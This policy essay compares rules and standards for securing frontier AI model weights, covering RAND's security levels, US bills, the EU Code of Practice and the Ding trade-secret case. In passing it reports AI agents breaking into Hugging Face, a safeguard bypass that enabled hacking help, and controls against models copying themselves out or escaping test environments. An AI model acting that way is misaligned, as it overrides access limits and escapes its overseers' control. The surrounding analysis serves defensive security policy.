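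The tightest cap, 13 kilobits a second, could also disrupt service for customers. It allows roughly 1,600 characters of plain text a second, and a server answering a few dozen people at once could need more. This probably helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. RAND wanted more research before a threshold was chosen.

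Anyone can check a numerical rule for mistakes before a company relies on it, which is not possible with a requirement of "reasonable" measures. For researchers at SL3, RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month each, with at most 50 accounts. One researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a one-terabyte weight file. But the 50 accounts together could send out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of the file, while the same passage gives 1 per cent a year as an example of a limit on total output. A regulator could find that mismatch with simple arithmetic and correct it.

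### Algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the 2024 framework to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. A data cap would not protect an insight that can be stated in a sentence. Because of improved methods, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, but a thief with the necessary computers, data and engineers could use stolen methods in every later model.

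Insights are much harder to confine because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Drawing on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal them. Six are specific to insights, such as getting an employee to reveal information in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit several of the 44, including exposed passwords and careless former employees.

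The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The study sets out five levels to match those for weights. At the second level, companies share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third adds formal compartments with their own confidentiality agreements, and the fourth uses encryption to separate the compartments. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to accept travel restrictions and live on site.

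The case for prescriptive rules is weaker for insights than for weights, because an inspector can count the copies of a file but not the people who have overheard an idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework descriptive and leave each organisation to decide which insights deserve protection. Trade secret law is better suited to protecting insights, since courts have long applied it to confidentiality agreements and departing employees. A legislature could still regulate weights strictly, but it should not expect those rules to keep a developer's methods from its rivals.

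### Section 1513 and the Pentagon's contractors

The closest thing to a prescriptive federal rule for weights is Section 1513 of the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, carries the text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The section orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security for AI systems that the department acquires, and then to make contractors follow it. It expressly covers model weights, insider threats and theft. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's own computers for intelligence and military work.

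In Section 1513, Congress left the specific controls to the Pentagon but told it to make the requirements proportionate to the risk, tailor them to each contractor's task and weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development. Posner described much the same balancing, but here officials would do it in advance and contractors could read the result. By Kaplow's definition, the finished requirements would be rules to the extent that they settled, before anyone acted, what contractors must do.

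The provision applies only to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, and only to the systems the Pentagon acquires. It would not bind a developer with no defence contracts, and it would probably not cover a contractor's unreleased model if the Pentagon had not acquired it.

Section 1513 also sets no date for finishing the framework. Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, notes that the Pentagon only had to send Congress a progress update by 16 June 2026. The existing certification scheme for defence contractors, which the framework must extend, took years to take effect. Until the Pentagon completes the framework and writes it into its contracting rules, the section does not require any developer to adopt a particular control.

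### Export controls

The Commerce Department has tried to regulate model weights through export law. In January 2025, under President Biden, it issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. The department defined these models partly by a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

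*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a year later, on 12 June 2026, the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, including to its own foreign employees in the United States. Officials acted after learning of a reported way around the models' safeguards that could have given users unrestricted help with hacking.

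Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. On 26 June, the department exempted about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies from the controls on access to Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Mills says the letter was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights, which is fair only because the 2025 rule never took practical effect.

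The letter was clear about what Anthropic had to do, and it took effect at once. But it was a poor model for protecting weights from theft. The officials were worried about what customers could do with the models, and thieves would ignore an export licence requirement. The letter was also a crude precaution against insiders because it restricted employees by nationality, whereas RAND would limit access to those who need the weights for their work.

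### Proposals in Congress

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026. According to Mills, it would require developers of the most powerful models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access before release, so that the agency could assess whether the models would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The rule is prescriptive because a developer either grants the access or does not. But it is about testing what models can do, and an NSA review would not by itself make a developer store its weights more safely. If "full access" included a copy of the weights, the government would have to guard that copy too.

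Other bills deal with weights more directly but leave the details to someone else:

- A Senate bill from the Congress that ended in January 2025 would have required frontier developers to implement cybersecurity standards against breaches and theft, with penalties for those that failed to comply with the act, according to Senator Hassan's office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.
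- The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the NSA write a security "playbook", as Congressman Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025) describes it. PYMNTS, a business news site, lists procedures for protecting weights, limiting insider threats and controlling network access among its contents. It would be guidance, so developers could ignore it.
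- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, would make developers with more than $500 million in revenue write, publish and follow their own frameworks, including one for the security of weights, according to Representative Trahan's office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Cybersecurity Dive adds that Congress's audit office would examine the measures protecting weights.

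The last of these comes close to what many supporters of binding rules oppose. On 16 September 2026, while senators were negotiating over a federal duty of care, 20 advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked that any AI law let the government, rather than the companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They also wanted compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further than Congress. They argued mainly that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow, citing that summer's AI incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts.

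The letter is evidence of broad support for binding law, but it does not mention the theft of weights, and a binding law need not be prescriptive. The signatories object to companies deciding for themselves how much safety is enough, which a flexible standard would let them do until a court or regulator intervened.

### Keeping the rules current

Attack methods change quickly, and a list that was sound when an agency published it may protect weights badly two years later. RAND's list is already partly out of date because it limits how many people can have access, but software agents, like the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, can now have access too. A company could keep to RAND's limit of 20 people who can copy the weights and still let any number of agents copy them. *AI Security Priorities* ranks frameworks for controlling what agents may do as the third most important task in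 the field.

Supporters of rules answer that the law can require an agency to revise the list on fixed dates. The agency would not have to rewrite all of it each time. Keeping few copies of the weights will probably be good advice for as long as companies have weights to protect, whereas RAND expected its recommendations on AI-specific defences, such as filters for malicious queries, to change rapidly. Careful drafting also helps, because a cap on outgoing data set at 5 per cent of the file's size adjusts as models grow, unlike one set in megabits. Even a percentage cap would need another look if much smaller models became dangerous, because a small file could leave without exceeding a low cap.

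Scheduled revision is a convincing answer only if the agency keeps to the schedule. The Commerce Department changed its demands on Anthropic twice in 18 days, but it was writing to one company and did not have to consult an industry. General regulations usually take months or years. Congress could press officials to act by making each rule expire unless the agency renewed it. But if the agency missed the deadline, developers would have no rule to follow.

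### Testing by attack

A company can also satisfy every item on a list and still leave its model weights easy to steal, which is the danger RAND saw in very prescriptive frameworks. It might train its staff, file its reports and buy the approved software, yet overlook a route to the weights that the people who wrote the list had not thought of.

The usual reply is to add a simulated attack to the list of requirements, since a company could not pass one with paperwork alone. At SL3, RAND would have a company hire an elite outside team to attack the system and give it substantial funding, the system's design and code, and an employee's login details. The company would also need two independent layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if the other failed completely, and the testers would treat the failure of either layer as a failure of the whole system. The number of layers rises to four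 at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4, the company would also check that the weights are still isolated by installing test software beside them that repeatedly tries to send data out.

Passing such a test shows that one team failed to get in with the money and time it had. That is good evidence of security against criminals and ordinary insiders, but weaker evidence of security against a state that can spend a year and $10 million on the attempt and may know of software flaws that nobody else has found.

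A company could also pass a test more easily by hiring a mediocre team to run it. *AI Security Priorities* ranks writing specifications for top-tier attack testing as the second most cost-effective task in AI security, so regulators do not yet have an agreed version to adopt. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells this kind of testing and could profit if governments required it. The paper discloses the conflict, and independent reviewers checked its recommendations for bias. A legislature that made the tests compulsory would still need someone other than the testing companies to decide what counts as a pass.

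## The case for combining a standard with specified minimums

A legislature can fix some security requirements in advance and leave the rest to judgement. Kaplow's reasoning supports using rules for frequent decisions, such as who may read the weights, and a standard for rare ones.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, argues that governing frontier AI takes standards, incentives for the leading developers to follow them, and evidence that they do. Four designs for weight security divide that work differently:

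| Design | Who writes the detail | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor with a duty above it | An agency writes the floor, and the developer chooses the rest | Government examiners or licensed auditors | A penalty for missing the floor or for carelessness above it |
| Goal defined by the attacker | The developer, with a list of controls as a default | A regulator that reads the developer's account of its security | An order or a fine for falling short of the goal |
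| Safe harbour | The bodies that publish security frameworks | A court, after a breach | The developer loses a defence, and the lawsuit goes on |
| Principles first, rules later | The developer at first, then increasingly the regulator | A regulator with close access to the company | Correction by the regulator, and later penalties for breaking specific rules |

### A listed control and an unlisted gap

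Suppose a company holds a one-terabyte weight file and follows every control on an official list. One control bars each account from sending more than 1 gigabyte a day out of the servers that hold the weights. A thief with one account would need 1,000 days to remove the file. But the company has 200 automated test accounts, which together could send it out in five days, and the list sets no limit on the accounts' combined transfers.

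In March, a security engineer warns managers about this gap, but they postpone the repair because it would interrupt testing for two days. In June, a criminal group takes over the test accounts and copies the weights. The company would have done nothing wrong under a law that consisted only of the list.

### A fixed floor with a duty above it

An agency could require a short list of controls, and the law could add a general duty to take reasonable measures against threats those controls don't address. The measures on which RAND's experts largely agreed would be natural candidates for the list. The general duty would cover new methods of attack and weaknesses specific to one company.

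*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a similar approach, in which the federal government would set binding standards for each developer's safety framework and send examiners to check compliance. The government would revise the standards periodically, drawing on the best industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent experts, so the minimum requirements could rise as practice improved.

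If a general duty applied on top of the specified minimums, the invented company would probably be at fault. It knew about the gap for three months, and closing it would have taken two days of testing, so Posner's balance of costs and benefits is easy to apply. An examiner who read the engineer's warning in April could also have ordered the repair before anyone stole the weights.

Critics of such schemes say that companies will treat the specified minimums as all they need to do. Once a company has passed its inspection, its security team may struggle to get money for anything the inspector did not ask for, and its lawyers can tell a jury that the government was satisfied. The general duty partly answers this objection, since American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care but not as proof of it. The duty has less effect on budgets, because managers will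 take it seriously only if regulators sometimes penalise a company that met the minimums, and with so few frontier developers those cases will be rare. Still, this is a better argument for enforcing the duty than for dropping the minimums, since a developer that does only what they require is safer than it would be if it did less.

### The EU's security goal

A law can instead specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop. The clearest example is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can use to show that they meet the AI Act's duty of adequate cybersecurity. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

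Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its security measures are meant to stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and take account of what the signatory's models can do now and will probably be able to do. Criminals and insiders correspond roughly to RAND's SL3. A developer must also prepare for foreign intelligence services only if they are "expected", and the developer is the first to decide that.

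The Code leaves the means less open than this wording suggests. An appendix pairs security objectives with listed controls, of which these are a selection:

| Objective | Listed control |
|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy of the weights | A secure internal register of devices and locations |
| Prevent unauthorised reading of stored weights | Encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys in a dedicated security chip |
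| Prevent unnecessary access | Explicit authorisation of people and software, with a check at least every six months |
| Make it harder to copy the weights out | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output |
| Keep hostile recruits away from the weights | Background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access |
| Stop a model from copying itself out | Isolated environments for running models and their code |

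The listed controls are defaults that a developer can replace with others that achieve the same objective, but it must justify each substitution to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Some entries are also vaguer than RAND's. For instance, the Code lists limiting the number of people with direct access to the weights but sets no maximum.

The Code's requirements also change with the risk. Developers can phase in security as a model becomes more capable, and a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption removes the duty to guard weights that would give a thief little advantage.

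The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, for the news service MLex, that Meta declined to sign. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still prove by other means that they comply with the AI Act's mandatory security duty. Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. They do not get immunity, because under the Code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

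CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter could serve as a minimum standard of practice and influence expectations outside Europe. That seems plausible for weight security in particular, because a developer gains little by guarding one copy of the weights to European standards if a thief can steal a less protected copy in Virginia.

An open-ended goal may be hard to audit. An inspector can compare a register of copies with the actual servers, but no similar record shows whether the company would withstand an attack by a criminal syndicate. The Code's provisions on outside checking are loose. It calls for independent security reviews where a company's "internal expertise is inadequate", which the company itself will usually judge, and for simulated attacks "as appropriate". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI developers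 lack features standard in more established industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A legislature could require the higher levels for more dangerous models.

Defenders of the Code can reply that it at least forces developers to put their reasoning in writing. A signatory must report to the AI Office its Security Goal, all its security measures and how the measures meet the goal, including how far they match guidance such as RAND's. It must also supply any available reports from outside reviewers. Officials can then challenge a weak argument even if they cannot prove that a system is secure. But the developer's report is due only when it puts a model on the market, and a thief can steal the weights earlier, during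 testing.

The invented company would struggle to show that it had complied with the Code. It limited the output of each account, so it could say it had used the listed control. But its goal had to cover outside criminals, and the engineer's warning showed that its measures would not stop them. Signatories must also update their reports when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for treating a model's risks as acceptable. If the company had already reported on this model, its breach arguably began soon after the March warning, well before the theft.

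### Ohio's safe harbour

Ohio's Data Protection Act rewards good security without requiring it. The act, which took effect in November 2018, covers personal information rather than model weights, but a legislature could use the same mechanism for weights. Locke Lord (2018), a law firm, reads the act as implying that a company has legally "reasonable security" if it follows selected industry frameworks.

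The protection applies when someone sues a company in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), alleging that poor security led to a data breach. The company can then raise an affirmative defence, which defeats an otherwise valid claim if the company proves the necessary facts. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, the company must show that it created, maintained and complied with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework.

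Ohio's statute lets companies choose from several security frameworks, including the widely used one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international ISO 27000 family. Companies in regulated fields can instead rely on certain federal security requirements, such as those for health data. A company's security programme must suit its size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of available tools. When a framework's publisher revises it, the company has a year to comply with the new version. Ohio's legislators therefore do not have to update the technical detail themselves, although a year is a long delay in a field that changes as fast as AI.

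There is little evidence that Ohio's law has improved security. IAPP's *Ohio's Data Protection Act*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the law has no enforcement mechanism, so companies will probably comply only if they value the defence enough to pay for the programme. Chartable's *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, a short description of another analysis, leaves open whether the frameworks protect data well enough. No study appears to have measured whether companies that adopted a programme suffered fewer breaches.

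Even good results from Ohio might not carry over to weights. Companies that hold customer records know that a breach can bring lawsuits, but nobody appears to have sued a frontier developer for harm done with stolen weights, so developers may see little value in a defence against such suits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found a related weakness in a frontier developer's own proposal for regulation, which called for liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor" but did not turn that principle into a workable standard.

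A safe harbour can also reward companies for paperwork rather than security. Ohio tries to prevent this by requiring companies to write a security programme and comply with it. That helps only if the programme is demanding, and RAND's warning about very flexible frameworks also applies. Ohio's test, "reasonably conforms", is itself a standard, so the parties may still argue about reasonableness.

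If a law like Ohio's covered weights, the invented company would begin with a strong defence, since it had followed the official list. But Ohio also requires a programme designed to protect against "any anticipated threats or hazards" to the information. A victim's lawyer would say that the company had anticipated this threat since March. The company would answer that the clause concerns the design of the whole programme, and that leaving a known fault unfixed does not always remove the defence. Both readings are possible, but if a court accepted the company's, the victims would bear the losses from a danger that its managers had known about.

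A legislature could deny the defence for known gaps, but companies might then avoid looking for gaps or discourage engineers from putting warnings in writing. A better rule would deny the defence for gaps that a competent developer should have found. A court would then have to decide which gaps those were, which is much the same question as what measures were reasonable.

### Principles first, rules later

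*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start mostly with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI be safe and secure, and add specific rules as knowledge improves. In the meantime, regulators and independent third parties would watch developers closely, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices.

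Schuett and colleagues treat principles and rules as the ends of a spectrum. To decide how specific a requirement should be, they ask how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters and how closely companies' incentives match the public interest. They then ask who has the knowledge to write the details, and who can update them quickly enough.

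Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices and conclude that most requirements should stay fairly abstract for now, including those for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities. They place security controls, including those for weights, in the middle of the spectrum from abstract to prescriptive. Such controls are complicated and depend on how each company has built its systems, and experts are unsure which AI-specific attacks are feasible and which defences work. But experts had already written fairly prescriptive guidance, such as RAND's study. Schuett and colleagues credit this to the national security community, which has long experience with spies and keeps some of its knowledge classified.

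The chapter's general recommendation rests on seven assumptions. Two of them, that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators lack expertise, look weaker for weight security than for AI safety as a whole. Both fairly describe research into how models behave, but government agencies have been protecting secrets from foreign states for much longer than AI companies have. By the chapter's own reasoning, rules for weights could therefore come sooner than rules for most other safety practices.

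Events since 2024 have partly followed this path. The EU's Code, published in 2025, combines an open goal with a default list, which puts it near the middle of the spectrum. It is weak independent support for the chapter, because the chapter's second author, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups. Congress has told the Pentagon to write requirements for its AI contractors. Expertise has developed more slowly. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology noted that the developer's proposal relied on private assessors whom somebody would have to organise from scratch. It suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

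Under this approach, the regulator would decide whether the invented company was at fault. A well-informed official could find in April that the test accounts made the weights insecure and order a repair. If no official noticed, the regulator could still penalise the company after the theft for breaching the principle, and would presumably write a rule limiting total output. That rule would protect other developers' weights but could not recover the stolen file. To learn without waiting for thefts, regulators would have to study simulated attacks and near misses. They would also need a timetable for writing specific rules, because that work is easy to postpone. Regulation does not have to start with principles, either. As Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules and moved towards principles.

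### Senator Cantwell's framework

On 7 October 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an outline for regulating frontier AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says NIST should write clear, measurable and enforceable standards and update them regularly. Developers would not be allowed to release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards.

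This outline is closest to a fixed set of minimum requirements, with stronger safeguards for more dangerous systems. Its proposals for standards include no general duty to address risks the standards miss, so the invented company might escape blame unless NIST had worded the standards broadly. Its list of catastrophic risks includes software agents escaping from secure test environments, but not weight theft. An audit before release would also come late for weight security, for the same reason as the EU's report.

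### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Lori Trahan and four other members. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines minimum requirements with case-by-case judgement and deals with weights directly. The bill would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Such a developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework that covers "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". An independent auditor would check every year whether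 the company was following its framework.

A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks and would review them at least once a year. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls this rulemaking authority "narrow." Hashim and colleagues wrote that the bill has no binding federal safety standards, which is fair in that Congress itself would not specify any control. But the official could perhaps require every framework to include certain protections for weights, which would bring the bill close to setting a fixed minimum.

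Licensed verifiers would judge both whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it had followed its own framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a verifier, give it access to unredacted records and receive a report from it at least every six months. Developers would also have to report theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. That would make it harder to keep a theft quiet for commercial reasons.

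The bill's test of adequacy is a poor fit for security. It treats precautions as adequate if they ensure that the whole model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The invented company could therefore argue that its model's benefits outweighed the risk even with a serious security gap left open. Posner's balancing compares the cost of a precaution with the good it would do, so a two-day repair that closed the gap would plainly be worthwhile.

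The annual auditor might well clear the company too, if its framework repeated the official list and included no commitment to fix known faults. A verifier would have a better chance of catching the problem and could recommend a limit on total output. The company would then have to tell the verifier in writing what it had done or intended to do. The verifier would give the company an opinion on whether that was enough, and the company would have to include the opinion in a report to the government. If the danger was imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict the model. But the fines in the verification section, up to $1 million a day, are for offences such as withholding records or failing to file a response. A company that filed everything on time but did not fix the problem would not owe a fine under that section.

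## How courts judge security against a company's own staff

A flexible standard for model weights would be only as strict as the people applying it, and American courts have applied "reasonable measures" mostly in cases against insiders. *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (2010), by the lawyer David Almeling and his co-authors, found that the alleged thief was an employee or business partner of the owner in more than 85 per cent of cases. Their later study of state appeal courts put the share above 90 per cent.

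Those figures describe lawsuits, and the insiders' share of all thefts is probably lower, because an owner usually has to identify a thief before it can win in court, and a former colleague is much easier to identify than a hacking group abroad. But the courts' idea of adequate precautions comes from these lawsuits. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco applied that idea to one of the largest AI developers.

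### Google's precautions

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. In *United States v. Ding*, prosecutors accused him of stealing designs for Google's chips and for the systems that join thousands of chips into one supercomputer. None of the alleged secrets was a model's weights, but the case is useful because the jury had to decide whether an AI developer had protected valuable files well enough against an engineer who was allowed to read them.

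A prosecutor has to prove that the owner took reasonable measures, so the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes Google's in detail. Google had guards across its campus, cameras at most entrances and doors that opened only with a badge. Employees logged in with two-factor authentication, and the network identified each device before admitting it. A data loss prevention system monitored certain transfers, and Google logged what employees did, including uploads to services such as Google Drive. Automated tools and human analysts searched these logs for suspicious activity. The security team was supposed to receive an alert if someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another.

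Google also had its employees sign an agreement to hold its information "in strict confidence" and a code of conduct that required them to protect trade secrets. They took security training when they joined and periodically afterwards. According to the indictment, only employees whose work related to the alleged secrets had access to them.

Most jurors would probably think a company with all these measures was careful. Rockwell controlled its drawings far less tightly, and Judge Posner still thought a jury could find its precautions reasonable.

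### How 14,000 pages left

Starting in May 2022, Ding copied material from internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. A Google security manager told the jury that cutting and pasting had removed information identifying Google as the author (Eslinger 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). The uploads continued for almost a year. By the government's count, they came to 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages (Courthouse News, *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*).

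Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded another 66 files to a personal account while he was in China. The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial, describes the investigation that followed. On 8 December, a senior investigator named Bradley Fuller spoke to Ding by video. Ding denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. Fuller closed the case without discovering the 14,000 pages.

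Three weeks later, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own start-up, Zhisuan. Its investigators searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. They also found camera footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge in California while Ding was in China. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

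Google's logs already contained records of the uploads on 8 December, and if Fuller had searched them that day, he would probably have found what his colleagues found on 29 December. A written rule could have required that search whenever an employee uploaded confidential files to a personal account, and following it would have taken little effort. The false badge scans also look like the situation Google had designed its location alert for, but the indictment's account of the investigation mentions no alert.

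Ding would have had far more trouble taking weights this way. Even at a megabyte per page, a generous estimate, 14,000 pages would come to 14 gigabytes, or 1.4 per cent of a one-terabyte weight file. At his pace, copying the whole file would have taken nearly 70 years. A limit on total outgoing data would defeat that kind of theft. Monitoring that looks for a company's files might miss it, because an insider could compress or encrypt the weights first, much as Ding turned Google's documents into anonymous notes.

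### The argument over access and labels

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that they said in closing that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue. Some had no confidentiality notice. Ding's attorney Grant Fondo told the jury that Google's staff "weren't labeling things correctly" and that nobody seemed to understand the system. Another of his attorneys, Lora Krsulich, had mentioned in her opening statement a picture of a cartoon that Google had marked "Confidential", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

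The figure of 160,000 is hard to reconcile with the indictment, which describes access as limited to a subset of employees with relevant duties. Both could be accurate for different files, because the defence applied its figure only to "many" of the documents. For weights, access on that scale would be indefensible. It is 1,600 times the largest group that RAND would allow to run code on weights, even through a restricted system, at SL3, its first level of protection against insiders.

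However, information can remain a trade secret even when thousands of people know it, if all of them have promised to keep it confidential. This rule makes sense for a chip manual, which is useful only if engineers can read it. But a signed promise stops only employees who intend to keep it, and a larger workforce is likely to include more who do not.

The argument about poor labels was probably the weaker half of the defence. Labels help honest employees who are unsure whether a document is secret, and Ding's messages suggest that he knew. When a business partner in China asked him in 2022 whether Google's internal library had confidentiality requirements, he replied that the documents did, according to The Wire China. He added that the knowledge in his head would not be subject to them after he left.

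### What the jury decided

Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the jury deliberated for three hours before finding Ding guilty, on 29 January 2026, of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Each of seven categories of secrets was the subject of one theft count and one espionage count. To convict, the jurors must have found beyond reasonable doubt that Google took reasonable measures to protect at least one secret in each category.

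The jury convicted Ding on 14 counts but did not accept every alleged trade secret. The jurors had to mark which documents they believed were trade secrets that he had stolen. In a February motion, Ding's lawyers wrote that the jury had found 97 of 112 alleged secrets unproven, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). A month later, they wrote that the jury "did not find" those 97 proven beyond a reasonable doubt, as summarised in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). Both accounts leave 15 alleged secrets that the jury accepted. Reports of the trial mention 105 documents, and it is unclear why the motion has a higher total.

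Neither summary gives the jury's reason for rejecting the 97, so weak security was not necessarily the cause. The jurors may have thought that some of the information was already public in patents, as the defence had argued, or that it had no value on its own. They may have doubted the evidence about particular files. If they had found Google's logins, guards and employment agreements inadequate, all 112 would presumably have failed, because those measures applied across the company. Access and labelling did vary between documents, so weak protection could explain some of the 97, though the count alone does not show how many.

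### The judge's rulings and the sentence

On 29 June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of the thefts or order a new trial, and postponed a decision on the espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. The ruling does not establish that Google's security was good, because that finding concerns Ding's motives and a judge considering an acquittal after a verdict asks only whether a rational jury could have convicted.

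Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August because he found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as those charges required. At a hearing in June, he had pointed out that Ding finished the thefts by the spring of 2023, while the evidence of his plans to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling's conclusion that by that autumn Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

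An engineer who copied weights first and looked for a foreign buyer later might escape an espionage charge for the same reason, though prosecutors could still charge theft. The distinction matters much less for security, because the developer has lost control of the file either way.

The August ruling also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google's precautions still failed for a year and a half to expose the thief, and a professional industrial spy would probably do better.

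On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología* (Rosen, 2026) reports that the judge thought the recommended range of zero to six months too low for the seriousness of the crime. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years.

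Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding gave the files to anyone, which helps explain his short sentence. A thief who sold a model's weights would probably face a longer one, but punishing the thief would not recover the copies.

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding is appealing. If he raises the adequacy of Google's precautions, the Ninth Circuit could give AI developers their first appellate ruling on how well they must guard secrets from their own engineers. Such a ruling would be more useful than the verdict, because a jury's decision does not bind other courts.

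### Cases that owners lost

Owners sometimes lose because of how they handled secrecy with their own staff. One of the best-known examples is *Electro-Craft v. Controlled Motion* (1983). An employee of Electro-Craft, which made small electric motors, left to start a competing company, Controlled Motion, and hired some of his old colleagues. The trial court ruled for Electro-Craft, but the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed because Electro-Craft had not made reasonable efforts to keep its designs secret.

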